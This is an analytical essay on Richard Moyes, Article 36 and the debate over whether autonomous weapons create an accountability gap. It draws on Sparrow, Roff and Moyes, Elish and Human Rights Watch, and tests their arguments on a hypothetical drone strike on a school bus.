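# Richard Moyes on accountability as a reason for meaningful human control of weapons

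## Richard Moyes, Article 36 and the question of who answers for a weapon

Meaningful human control is a phrase used in the international debate on autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without further human action once someone has activated them. It expresses the demand that people keep more than formal control over every individual attack. The phrase comes from Article 36, a small British organisation that works to reduce the harm weapons do. Richard Moyes, one of its two founders, promoted the phrase among diplomats and campaigners. He counts accountability among its elements, meaning that somebody has to answer for it when a weapon kills the wrong people. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Participants disagree about whether nobody would be answerable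 for a weapon outside such control, or whether existing law already makes someone responsible.

### From a ban to a standard of control

Moyes came to the subject from work on landmines and cluster bombs. According to Article 36, he set up and managed bomb-disposal projects for the Mines Advisory Group, a British charity, and later became director of policy at Landmine Action and co-chair of the Cluster Munition Coalition. He worked with Thomas Nash on the campaign against cluster bombs. Nash told UNA-UK that the two set up Article 36 because they could see no existing organisation that would leave them free to take up any weapons issue that needed attention. The organisation dates from 2011, according to openDemocracy's profile of Nash. It is named after the provision of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, that obliges states to determine whether a new weapon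 would be unlawful. Moyes is a director of Article 36 and serves on the British Ministry of Defence's AI ethics advisory panel. Until 2024 he also coordinated Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

On 5 March 2012 Matthew Bolton, Nash and Moyes published a call to ban autonomous armed robots. In a passage that Sophie Bobillier reprints in a teaching case for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), they compare a landmine that explodes under the pressure of a foot to an armed robot that fires at a shape on an infrared sensor. In both cases a signal sets off violence automatically, which they called "killing by machine". They worry in that passage that people can rarely use such weapons in a way that distinguishes soldiers from civilians, but they do not discuss who would answer for the deaths.

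Article 36's *Killer robots debate gets serious* describes the organisation as the first non-governmental body to call for a ban, but credits the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and scholars, with earlier work from 2009. In October 2012 several organisations met in New York and agreed to campaign together. A month later Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School published a detailed case against the weapons, and the US Department of Defense issued a directive calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

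By April 2013 Article 36 had changed the form of its demand in response to British policy. A defence minister had promised the House of Lords that weapons "will always be under human control", but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note held that an uncrewed aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensors, with no person approving the shot, provided the system properly assessed the legal principles. In *Killer Robots*, a paper on this policy, Article 36 pointed out that somebody always sets a few parameters before a mission, and that this alone is not enough control. It therefore asked for a positive duty in international law to keep each attack under meaningful human control. It still wanted the ban, as part of that wider duty, and it listed accountability among the requirements.

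The paper is the organisation's rather than Moyes's own, but he publicly supported its demand the same month, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in London. "It doesn't seem a lot to ask," he said in a press release, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). Moyes (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, credits the phrase "meaningful human control" to Article 36, as does the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014). The term "human control" was older, and both supporters and opponents of these technologies had used it. Article 36 added "meaningful" and tied control to the individual attack, although UNIDIR noted that other speakers soon began to omit the reference to attacks.

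### Weapons and attacks

The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* records that no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon existed when experts and officials from 21 states met in Geneva in March 2014. Most proposed definitions are close to the one Christof Heyns, then UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, used in his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council: a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

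That description covers some weapons already in service. In a briefing for the CCW meeting of May 2014, Article 36 gave the example of Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile. Its radar seeker compares what it detects with a stored target signature, and the missile keeps searching until it finds a match or destroys itself. Its users can restrict it to targets inside a designated box. In Afghanistan the rules of engagement required a person to monitor each engagement until impact, which led to extra mechanisms for human oversight. Human Rights Watch uses a narrower term, "fully autonomous weapon", for a weapon that selects and strikes targets without meaningful human control. If its crew confines it to a small box, a Brimstone may be autonomous but not fully autonomous in that sense.

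"Attack" is a term of international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought and protects civilians. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The Definition of an "Attack" under the Law of Armed Conflict*, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". This wording sets no limit on size or duration, but the Red Cross commentary, as the Case Matrix Network reports it, defines an attack as a specific military operation limited in time and place.

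The limit matters because a commander judges lawfulness attack by attack. She must take precautions, distinguish military targets from civilians, and refrain if the civilian harm she expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Article 36 therefore called for human control over individual attacks. It also conceded that states would have to discuss where one attack ends and the next begins. This is usually clear for an artillery barrage, but much less so for a machine that searches a province for several days and may strike at any time.

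### Five ways of being answerable

A person or state is responsible for an act when others rightly attribute the act and its consequences to them, legally or morally. Accountability is the process that should follow, in which investigators, courts or superiors identify those responsible, make them answer for what they did and, where due, punish them or make them pay compensation.

The debate draws on five kinds of responsibility. A person is morally responsible for an act when it is appropriate to praise or blame her for it, and philosophers commonly require that she had some control over what she did. Direct criminal liability requires an act and a guilty mind. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, generally requires that the accused meant to cause the result or was aware that it would occur in the ordinary course of events.

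Command responsibility can make a superior liable for crimes she did not commit herself. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if she knew, or should have known, that forces under her effective control were committing crimes or about to do so, and she failed to prevent or punish them. Civil liability is a duty to pay for damage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that some forms of civil liability require only fairly simple causal control over events, whereas criminal liability usually depends on knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Under state responsibility, a state is responsible when its armed forces break international law, whether or not any individual is guilty of a crime.

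One event can therefore give rise to some of these and not others. For example, a state may owe reparation for a bombing in which no soldier committed a crime. Writers on autonomous weapons use the term "accountability gap" for cases where someone has suffered unlawful harm and no process can adequately hold any individual to account.

### Where the idea of a gap came from

The idea predates the campaign and originated outside the debate over weapons. Andreas Matthias, a programmer who turned to philosophy, published it in 2004 in *The responsibility gap*, which the Galway lecturer John Danaher, quoted by The Irish Times (2023), described as an obscure article in an obscure journal. Matthias began with the ordinary rule for machines, under which the operator answers for the results if the machine works as its maker specified, and the maker answers if it does not. The rule is fair because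 responsibility follows control, and the operator gains control from a manual that explains what the machine will do. Whoever lights a candle that burns down the house is therefore to blame, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is.

Learning machines upset this arrangement. A conventional programmer writes each instruction and can find and correct each mistake, but the designer of a neural network has only numerical weights that nobody can read directly, and must infer from tests what the network has learned. If a system keeps learning by trial and error after delivery, errors are part of how it works, and its surroundings shape its behaviour as much as its designer did. Matthias imagined a lift of this sort that strands an executive for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted that particular failure. Matthias concluded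 that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them, and he called this the responsibility gap.

He mentioned missile targeting systems only in passing, and he did not think society could realistically give up learning machines. He allowed in a footnote that a manufacturer might still answer for selling such lifts without proper warning. The footnote raises a difficulty for every later version of the argument, since a person who cannot control what a machine does may still have been free not to use it.

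Robert Sparrow (2007), in an article also called *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war and drew the conclusion that Matthias had avoided. His premise is that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially civilian deaths. One reason he gave is that respect for an enemy requires at least that somebody take responsibility for the decision to kill him; without that, Sparrow wrote, we treat him "like vermin". The other is that if nobody can identify those responsible for war crimes, nobody can prosecute them, with disastrous effects on how armies fight. The premise allows for accidents, because it rules out a weapon only if the weapon's nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold individuals responsible for the casualties. Sparrow thought that anti-personnel mines already have this fault, because no one decides who will step on them.

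Sparrow then supposed that an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The aircraft is working properly and its orders are clear, but it bombs them for bad reasons of its own. He considered three candidates for the blame and rejected each.

The programmer is responsible only if she was negligent, and she may not have been. She may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets. More fundamentally, a machine that learns from experience can make choices she neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming her for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

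Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, by analogy with long-range artillery, where whoever orders the fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target. Sparrow granted that the analogy may be close enough if autonomy means only that a weapon is sometimes unpredictable. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence its actions without determining them, and at some point it becomes unfair to hold her responsible for the choice.

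That leaves the machine, but people could hold it responsible only if they could punish it, and punishment requires something that can suffer. A machine whose suffering had the same moral weight as a human being's would be a person, and sending it to die would defeat the purpose of using machines to spare soldiers.

Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but are too young to bear full blame. He concluded that using the weapons would be unfair either to those they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

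Sparrow's case against holding the commander responsible is the weakest of the three, and his whole argument depends on it. It works only if the machine chooses in a stronger sense than a shell drifting in the wind does, and Sparrow admitted that this sense "must remain somewhat mysterious". He also said that existing fire-and-forget weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those raised by other modern long-range weapons. His argument therefore applies to machines more independent than any in service when he wrote.

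Six years before Article 36's paper, Sparrow did consider human control as a remedy. He thought that requiring a person to approve each use of lethal force would avoid the problem for a time, but that the pace of combat and the vulnerability of radio links would push armies to drop the requirement. He also saw that approval might not settle who should answer. If a pilot fires because a computer has wrongly marked an aircraft as hostile, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible.

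### The school bus

The sensor-fused weapon in Article 36's 2014 briefing is a plainer case than a robot with motives. It searches an area that its user has chosen for objects that match stored parameters, such as the heat signature of a combat vehicle's engine, and fires a projectile when it finds a match. After launch, the commander has no further control over what it hits within that area. Article 36 observed that other vehicles have engines too, so a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might match. Neither the manufacturers nor the states that fielded such weapons had published which civilian objects fitted the profile, or what tests they had run to find out.

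In a hypothetical strike, a commander expects enemy armoured vehicles and orders the launch of a small uncrewed aircraft. It carries a warhead, a heat sensor and the stored signature of an armoured vehicle's engine. It circles over the area she has set and dives at the first object that matches. The weapon does not learn or change the signature after launch. She knows that it will strike anything that matches, but she does not know which civilian vehicles match, because the manufacturer never tested it against buses and the army bought it without asking for such tests. The sensor registers a school bus as a match, and the aircraft destroys the bus, killing the driver and the children on board. Every component worked as its designers intended, and nobody meant to hit a bus.

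In the first version, the area is one kilometre of road and the search can last no more than five minutes. A surveillance drone films the road, and the commander has the picture on a screen in front of her. She can call off the weapon until it begins its dive. The bus is in the picture when she gives the order, but the scenario leaves open whether she notices it.

In the second version, the weapon searches a region of several thousand square kilometres, including villages and a town, for up to four days. The commander knows that people live there, but she has no live picture of the region and loses contact with the weapon an hour after launch. On the third morning the bus sets out on its usual route, and she learns of the strike that evening.

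## How Moyes ties responsibility to human control

Article 36 made accountability one of three requirements for meaningful human control in its April 2013 paper on British policy, though it allowed that there might be others. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, why a particular object has been suggested as a target, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assessed the information and carried out the attack must be accountable for the outcomes.

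The people held accountable are therefore those who knew and acted. But Article 36 did not explain in 2013 why accountability is part of control rather than something that control makes possible. In its May 2014 briefing, it went only slightly further, calling responsibility and accountability "concomitant" with control, meaning that they accompany it.

The fuller reasoning appeared in April 2016, in two papers for a CCW meeting in Geneva. Moyes prepared *Key elements of meaningful human control*, drawing on work with Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes 2016) sets out the same elements and discusses accountability in much more detail.

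### Only people apply the law

Moyes thinks it is confused to ask, as diplomats often do, whether an autonomous weapon could follow the law. Engineers may program a weapon to fire at heat patterns common to armoured vehicles, but the weapon is then running a process, not applying a rule about military targets. The commander applies the rule when she works out what the process will do and decides whether an attack on that basis would be lawful. Moyes cites the international lawyer Marco Sassòli, who told a Red Cross meeting in 2014 that "only human beings are addressees of international humanitarian law".

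Article 36 had given a reason for this in 2013. No formula tells a commander when expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and lawyers and governments disagree about which harms and advantages to count. People settle such cases by moral judgement and then argue about the results, and the law develops through those arguments. Article 36 added that choosing to obey a rule has value only if one could have chosen to break it, and doubted that anyone would want to deploy a machine that was free to break the law.

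The argument does not depend on how good the technology is. Even a sensor that distinguished buses from tanks better than any soldier would not be making a legal judgement. A sceptic can accept this and reply that a commander who relies on an accurate sensor is applying the law herself. Moyes's premise implies that a machine cannot bear legal duties, but it does not show how much the commander must know or how often she must decide. It also implies that the legal duty always stays with humans. Article 36 drew that conclusion in 2014, when it wrote that responsibility for legal judgements remains with whoever plans or decides upon an attack. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody would be responsible.

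### One judgement for each attack

Moyes uses the structure of Additional Protocol I to work out how often a person must decide. A target must offer a military advantage at the time of the attack, the planners must verify what it is, and there should be a way to cancel or suspend the attack. Moyes infers that a machine may not pick out a military objective and attack it unless a person has made a legal judgement about that objective in those circumstances. The machine also may not go on to another attack without a new judgement. He accepts that one attack can include several strikes, for example on the vehicles of a single group.

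The weak point is that it is uncertain how much counts as one attack. Armed forces distinguish the tactical level, where units fight particular engagements, from the operational and strategic levels above it. If an army treats a four-day search of a province as one attack, the commander judges the whole operation once, at the start. She may find the total expected civilian harm acceptable even though some of the strikes would be unlawful if judged separately. She also cannot know what will be on a given road on the third day. She has still made a judgement, but it has very little content. Roff and Moyes therefore insist on control at the tactical level, and reject the defence that someone higher up ordered the operation.

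In statements collected as *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015), Article 36 said that users have less control over a weapon's effects when it operates for longer, when it covers a wider area, when its description of a target is broader, or when more of the people and objects around it match that description. Moyes adds that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a smaller area of land, so a single limit in kilometres or minutes would not suit every case.

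Moyes also sees a risk to the reviews of new weapons that Additional Protocol I requires. If autonomous weapons lead states to read "attack" more broadly, reviewers will apply a looser test to those weapons. He does not claim that states have already done this, and a state could avoid it by reading the word narrowly. But he objects that existing law does not settle how narrowly states must read it.

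### What accountability adds to control

Both 2016 papers divide control into four elements:

- Predictable, reliable and transparent technology. The weapon responds as expected, is not prone to failure, fails safely when it does fail, and its actual users can understand how it works.
- Accurate information about the outcome the user wants, the technology, and the context in which she will use it.
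- Timely human judgement and action, and a potential for timely intervention. Someone starts the weapon while the information is still current, and there is a way to stop it if it runs for long.
- Accountability to a certain standard.

Moyes gives accountability only two sentences in his own paper, but Roff and Moyes describe two functions for it. It assigns responsibility or liability to particular people after something goes wrong, with sanctions proportionate to the wrongdoing and the harm. It also shapes conduct beforehand, because people who expect consequences for what they do or fail to do have a reason to meet the standard. For example, a commander who knows she will have to explain a strike has good reason to ask, before she launches it, what the weapon's sensor will match as a target.

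The same reasoning extends accountability beyond the commander. She did not test the sensor, write the manual or collect the intelligence, and if she alone faces consequences, the people who did have less reason to do that work well. Roff and Moyes doubt that designers will build for human control unless somebody outside expects it of them. They place primary accountability on the person whose action most directly ties the system together, and extend it to the organisations that produced the system. Moyes says an investigation would probably start with the decision to launch, and might then trace the fault to a malfunction or bad information. In 2017 Article 36 applied this to weapon reviews, advising reviewers to check that a weapon and its operating procedures allow for command responsibility, and that somebody is also accountable for the technical performance of the weapon and its components.

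None of these papers defines the "certain standard". Sanctions should be proportionate, but the papers do not specify whether a reprimand could ever be enough for a destroyed bus, or how much fault a court would have to find.

### Tools, not agents

Roff and Moyes think many puzzles about accountability arise because people treat autonomous weapons as moral or legal agents rather than as tools. For instance, they criticize the lawyer Geoffrey Corn for wanting to subordinate the weapon to responsible command, as a soldier is, without explaining how something that is not an agent can be subordinated in this way. With a tool, the questions are who used it, for what purpose and with what knowledge.

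Roff and Moyes also point out that existing law links liability to control, since command responsibility depends on "effective control" over subordinates. A commander who orders a crime is responsible for the order and for what her subordinates did. Roff and Moyes propose using this framework for autonomous weapons. Where it falls short, they would refine commanders' duties using strict liability (liability without proof of fault), recklessness or dereliction of duty.

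This supports their general point more than any particular verdict. In this doctrine, effective control means control over people who can commit crimes and whom a superior can punish. A heat sensor cannot commit a crime, so if the weapon is a tool, command responsibility does not make the commander answerable for what the sensor does. It would apply if one of her officers launched the weapon criminally and she did nothing about it. The paper also reports a proposal of Roff's own that fits the advice less well. She compares near-term advanced weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines, whose handlers may be guilty of dereliction of duty if they fail to train and care for them properly. A trained animal is neither an agent in law nor much like an ordinary tool.

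### The argument applied to the bus

In the five-minute search of a single road, the commander has much of what Moyes asks for, since she can see the road and call the weapon off, but she does not understand the weapon. Moyes discussed almost this case in *Target profiles* (2019), whose title refers to the sets of conditions under which such weapons apply force. If a profile covers the heat of any vehicle engine, he wrote, it would be "wholly unsatisfactory" for a commander to plead that she did not know it included civilian vehicles. He also thought it wrong to test a sensor only on armoured vehicles and then tell commanders that it targets only those.

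Both criticisms apply here. The commander launched a weapon she did not understand at a road where a bus was visible on her screen. Either she noticed the bus and could have waited, or she overlooked it. An inquiry that begins with her should also examine the manufacturer and the army, because of the missing tests. Article 36 observed in 2017 that a weapon with a broad target profile may need tighter limits on area and time. The limits here were tight enough that she could have made up for her ignorance by treating every vehicle as a possible target and launching only when there were no civilian vehicles on the road. She probably had enough control to prevent the deaths and did not use it.

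In the four-day search the commander had no such option. Her information was at least two days old when the bus set out, and she had long since lost contact with the weapon. At launch she had no specific military objective, only any armoured vehicle in the region. The aircraft strikes only once, so it cannot move from one attack to the next, but Moyes notes that such a weapon's chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are in the area. Suppose ten armoured vehicles and ninety civilian ones in the region match the signature, and the aircraft is equally likely to meet any of them first. On average, nine launches in ten would destroy a civilian vehicle. The commander could not have calculated these odds, because she knew neither which vehicles match the signature nor how many there were.

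Even so, the person who launched the weapon can be held responsible for the launch, since she sent it over inhabited country aware of how little she knew. If her superiors had approved four-day searches as routine, they share the blame. But nobody judged whether to strike that vehicle on that morning. Moyes's case against such a search rests on that missing judgement and does not require everyone to be blameless.

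### Is the argument circular?

Roff and Moyes treat accountability as one of the elements of control. They also write that accountability becomes "more straightforward" once states accept a requirement of control, because it is then established who is responsible. If read as definitions, these claims are circular, because control would be meaningful only if someone were accountable, and someone would be accountable only if she had control.

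Accountability does its two jobs at different times, which largely removes the problem. A system of inquiries and penalties exists before the launch and affects how carefully people test, plan and watch. A finding against a particular commander comes later and depends on what she knew and did. Traffic law works in much the same way, since the prospect of prosecution makes drivers more careful, and a court convicts a particular driver because she was at the wheel.

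Including accountability in the definition of meaningful human control still makes the claim that control secures accountability partly true by definition, so the claim gives nobody a reason to want control. It has substance only if the other three elements lead to accountability by themselves. To a large extent they do, because they mean that the same identifiable people have knowledge and act deliberately, and courts and people making ordinary moral judgements look for that combination.

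The definition also gives an odd result for a sniper who sees his target clearly and can hold his fire, but whose army never investigates shootings. Judged by the four elements, his control is deficient. It seems more natural to say that he has control and his army lacks accountability. Roff and Moyes could fairly reply that they mean control over a whole system of people and machines, but "control" then means much more than one person's control over one attack.

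### Blame without control

Someone who had little control can also be held to account. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and an operator in this position absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators, misled by another reading, shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored earlier trouble with the plant's filters. Elish found a similar pattern after an Uber test car, a Volvo, killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.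 Uber's software had failed to recognise the woman, and Volvo's own safety features were switched off while that software was driving. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver, who had been looking down, might face charges.

Elish was writing about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not about legal liability or weapons. She also notes that operators do not always take the blame. In the case of the Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s, it fell on the software and its manufacturer instead of the technicians. But an operator still might be blamed. Suppose the army had kept contact with the aircraft during the four-day search and given a sergeant ten seconds to veto each dive, with only the word "match" on his screen. Investigators could identify him within the hour, although he could not have told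 a bus from a tank.

Accountability is therefore not evidence of control, and an army could satisfy the fourth element on paper by appointing someone to take the blame. Roff and Moyes guard against this by starting from the premise that pressing a "fire" button at a computer's prompt, without understanding, is not control in any substantive sense. They also require that responsibility be shared equitably.

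Moyes addressed the problem directly in November 2019 in *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"*, his response to eleven principles that the CCW's member states had just adopted. One of them provides for accountability through a responsible chain of human command. Moyes thought this principle had some use as an answer to people who think an accountability gap is inevitable, since it implies that such gaps come from faulty human management rather than from technology itself. He thought a better-formulated worry was that an institution might authorise a weapon with so much freedom of action that its commander is accountable "but not reasonably responsible for the outcomes produced". He feared that armed forces would gradually accept this, or would spread responsibility and accountability so thinly that no one really bore either.

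Moyes has thus never based his case on the claim that no individual could be held to account. In 2016 Roff and Moyes mentioned the accountability gap as something that "others posit", citing Human Rights Watch's report *Mind the Gap*. They argue that only people have duties under the law of war, that these people owe a judgement on each attack, and that they cannot make a real one without knowing the weapon and the place. Most of this argument would hold even if a court could always find someone to convict. But accountability would then lose some of its force as a separate reason for control, because the main objection to the four-day search would be the empty judgement rather than any difficulty in finding a defendant.

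### From accountability to understanding

Moyes has moved in this direction in his work since 2019. Article 36's *Statement on human control to the UN discussions on autonomous weapons*, which he delivered in March 2019, took up other delegations' distinction between "control by design", which concerns how a system functions in the abstract, and "control in use". The two bus strikes show why the distinction matters, since the sensor and the stored signature are the same in both.

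In August Moyes proposed corresponding rules that would ban weapons that target people, weapons that can change their own target profiles after activation, and weapons whose profiles nobody can effectively understand. Users of all other sensor-based weapons would have to understand them, take responsibility for them, and limit the area, duration and number of strikes. That November, Moyes (2019) presented the same combination of bans and duties more briefly in *A structure for regulating 'autonomy' in weapons systems*.

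Moyes was wary even of features meant to protect civilians, such as a weapon holding its fire when it recognises an ambulance. The law presumes that things are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, but such a weapon would spare only what its makers had designed it to recognise. A commander might also rely on the weapon instead of checking for civilians. Moyes therefore suggested a rule that commanders must not assume, in their legal judgements, that a weapon will identify and avoid civilians by itself.

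In *International law and safeguarding human control*, a talk at a conference hosted by Austria in September 2021, Moyes (2021) spoke of people's responsibility to make legal judgements and did not use the word "accountability". He compared the commander's position with that of organisations under European data protection law, which must give meaningful information about the logic involved when they make automated decisions about people. He argued that a commander should likewise be able to explain what will cause her weapon to fire.

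In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* (September 2025), Moyes reported that 42 states considered the draft rules under discussion at the CCW ready for negotiation. Britain was not among them. Moyes valued the draft's requirement of "appropriate human judgement and control" because it protects the role of human decision makers in the law, but regretted that the draft did not ban weapons that target people.

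Campaigners still link control to accountability more tightly than Moyes does. Stop Killer Robots, the coalition he once coordinated, told delegates in its *Statement on Box V* (March 2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Read strictly, that would mean nobody could properly answer for the four-day search, although the commander plainly can answer for launching it.

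In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the drafters had deleted a line requiring a weapon's effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable "to those responsible for their use". By September, Human Rights Watch (2026) was urging states to preserve provisions on all four qualities, along with measures to promote accountability. Roff and Moyes drew up a similar list in 2016. The deleted phrase matters in the bus example because it would have made clear that the commander, and not only an engineer at the factory, must be able to explain what the sensor matches.

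## Human Rights Watch's argument that no individual would be held to account

Human Rights Watch made the fullest case for an accountability gap in two reports produced with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Bonnie Docherty, who works for both organisations, wrote them with the help of students.

The earlier report, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (November 2012), is mainly about whether fully autonomous weapons could comply with the law of war, with one short chapter on accountability. Docherty considered the commander, the programmer and the robot, as Sparrow had, and added the manufacturer. She thought that arms makers rarely answer for how buyers use their products, especially if they disclosed the risk of malfunction, and that civilians impoverished and displaced by war are unlikely to sue a company in a foreign court. She concluded that there was no fair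 and effective way to hold any of the four legally responsible. Her further objection, that punishing people would not deter the robots themselves, is a poor one because the point of punishment would be to influence the people who build and launch them.

Human Rights Watch also conceded in the chapter that command responsibility would probably, and rightly, apply if a commander knew in advance that a weapon might act unlawfully against civilians and recklessly deployed it anyway. The four-day search that ended with the school bus comes close to that description.

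### Why a person and not only a state

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) expanded the chapter into a 38-page legal argument about individuals and companies. Its thesis is narrower than the slogan that no one answers for a killer robot, because Docherty conceded that holding the state that used the weapon responsible would be relatively easy and might change that state's conduct. If the strike on the bus was unlawful, the state whose army launched the aircraft would owe reparation.

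The concession helps the families less than it seems, because a state can be responsible under international law and still be immune from their lawsuit. Human Rights Watch cites a 2012 judgment in which the International Court of Justice upheld states' immunity from civil suits even over serious violations of international law. The families would probably need their own government to take up the claim.

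Docherty wanted personal accountability mainly for deterrence and retribution. She cited the legal scholar Dinah Shelton on research that links more certain consequences to fewer offences. Roff and Moyes would also stress deterrence. Retribution is a way to recognise that someone wronged the victim. Identifying particular offenders also discourages people from blaming a whole nation, which can make reconciliation easier. Docherty valued compensation too, but not as a substitute for deterrence or retribution.

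She also cites two legal duties. The Fourth Geneva Convention and Additional Protocol I oblige states to prosecute grave breaches, such as wilfully attacking civilians or launching an attack knowing it will be disproportionate. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights entitles people whose rights have been violated to an effective remedy, and the UN Human Rights Committee considers that a failure to investigate may itself breach the covenant.

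The duty to prosecute covers less than the argument needs. A grave breach requires a guilty mind, so if nobody had one, the state has no duty to prosecute anyone. Docherty uses "criminal act" for conduct that would be a crime if someone did it with intent. In the press release for the report, Human Rights Watch (2015) quoted her as saying that a weapon's acts could amount to war crimes "if a person carried them out". But a pilot who destroys a bus because he honestly mistakes it for a troop carrier has not committed a war crime either. Docherty objected that calling such deaths an accident or a glitch would trivialise them. That is a reason to want someone to answer for them, but it does not show that existing law requires a conviction.

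### The machine and the person who launched it

The aircraft in the four-day search meets the definition of a fully autonomous weapon, since nobody could intervene after the first hour. But in 2015 Human Rights Watch wrote that such weapons did not yet exist, and it had in mind machines that would determine for themselves whom to kill. An aircraft with a stored heat signature is much cruder and more predictable than that, so it is a hard test of the argument.

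A court could not convict the aircraft, because it cannot intend to destroy a bus and international criminal courts try only human beings. Sparrow had also argued that nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer, and in this case the aircraft was destroyed along with the bus. Human Rights Watch sees this as a new kind of accountability gap, because until now a person whom a court could try had selected the target. Its argument holds only if the machine has taken the soldier's place. If the machine is a tool, as Roff and Moyes maintain, the commander is still the attacker.

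Docherty argues that if the aircraft is like a soldier, the commander did not order it to hit the bus, and if it is like an ordinary weapon, the commander is unlikely to have foreseen that it would kill civilians. Human Rights Watch concludes that in either case the commander is directly responsible only if she deployed the aircraft intending to commit a crime. Elsewhere in the same discussion, the test is whether the decision to deploy it amounted to an intention to commit an indiscriminate attack.

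The difference in wording matters in the case of the bus. The commander did not want to kill children, but she knew that people lived in the region and that the weapon would strike anything that matched. A prosecutor could argue that sending it over the whole region was itself the crime. Docherty's reasoning is weakest here because it assumes that the deaths were unforeseeable. The commander could have foreseen that the weapon might hit some civilian vehicle, even if she could not have foreseen the strike on this bus.

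Her lawyers would reply that she did not know whether any civilian vehicle matched, and that under the Rome Statute knowing that harm might occur is generally not enough. They might well win. A commander who had asked for tests and learned that buses matched would be easier to convict than one who had never asked. This supports Docherty's worry about deterrence, since it gives commanders a reason not to ask for tests.

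Human Rights Watch also expects that a crime would be hard to prove even where someone intended it. An operator and a programmer each give the weapon something like orders, there are often many programmers, and each person can blame the others. In the bus case, the commander might say the army had told her the weapon was for use against armoured vehicles, while the manufacturer might say the army never asked about buses. Docherty analyses the criminal liability of programmers and manufacturers in the same way, and they may know even less than the commander about the circumstances in which the weapon will operate.

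### Command responsibility

Command responsibility looks more promising because it punishes a superior for what she failed to do. Human Rights Watch treats the weapon as her subordinate and finds four obstacles to holding her responsible.

The most basic obstacle is that command responsibility requires the subordinate to have committed a crime, complete in all its elements, and a machine cannot commit one. Command responsibility therefore "would never be available", according to the report's summary. That goes further than the 2012 report, in which Human Rights Watch expected command responsibility to cover reckless deployment. The later view fits the doctrine better, though the earlier one is closer to an ordinary judgement about who was to blame for the four-day search.

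Even if a court set this problem aside, Docherty argues, the commander would need to have known of the crime or had reason to know of it. The commander would know only if the weapon reported its target before striking, and if she could then review and veto the strike, the weapon would not be fully autonomous. Human Rights Watch cites judgments of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia under which a commander has reason to know only after receiving information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. A commander who never received such information is not liable for negligently failing to find out more.

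Docherty asks whether a past mistake by one robot would put a commander on notice about every robot of the same model. For the bus weapon it should, because identical sensors with the same stored signature will tend to match the same buses. The question is harder for weapons that keep learning after delivery, since they may come to behave differently from one another. The phrase "should have known" in the Rome Statute may also set a stricter standard for commanders than the Yugoslav tribunal applied, so the International Criminal Court might be less willing to excuse ignorance.

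The commander must also have failed to prevent or punish the crime. She cannot punish a machine, and she may be unable to stop one that acts faster than she can or has lost contact. Human Rights Watch adds that judges who know little about robotics may hesitate to reject a commander's claim that nobody could have foreseen what the weapon did. Docherty admits in a footnote that the commander could prevent a crime by not deploying the weapon, but says that an army that held it back without foreseeing any crime would lose the benefit of owning it. That reply is weak in the case of the four-day search, because the commander had good reason to hesitate before she launched.

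Finally, the commander must have effective control, which the tribunals define as the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. This obstacle largely repeats the previous one, but Human Rights Watch notes that a commander is not liable under this doctrine for crimes committed while she lacked effective control, whatever her rank. In the bus case, she had lost contact long before the strike. On this reading, an army that buys weapons able to operate without a radio link also reduces its commanders' risk of prosecution.

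### The accountability-free period

When a soldier commits a crime that his commander had no reason to expect, a court can still try the soldier, but with a fully autonomous weapon there is no soldier to try. Human Rights Watch therefore describes an "accountability-free period" that lasts until the commander has notice of the weapon's unlawful acts. During this period, the weapon could repeat those acts and no human would have a duty to stop it.

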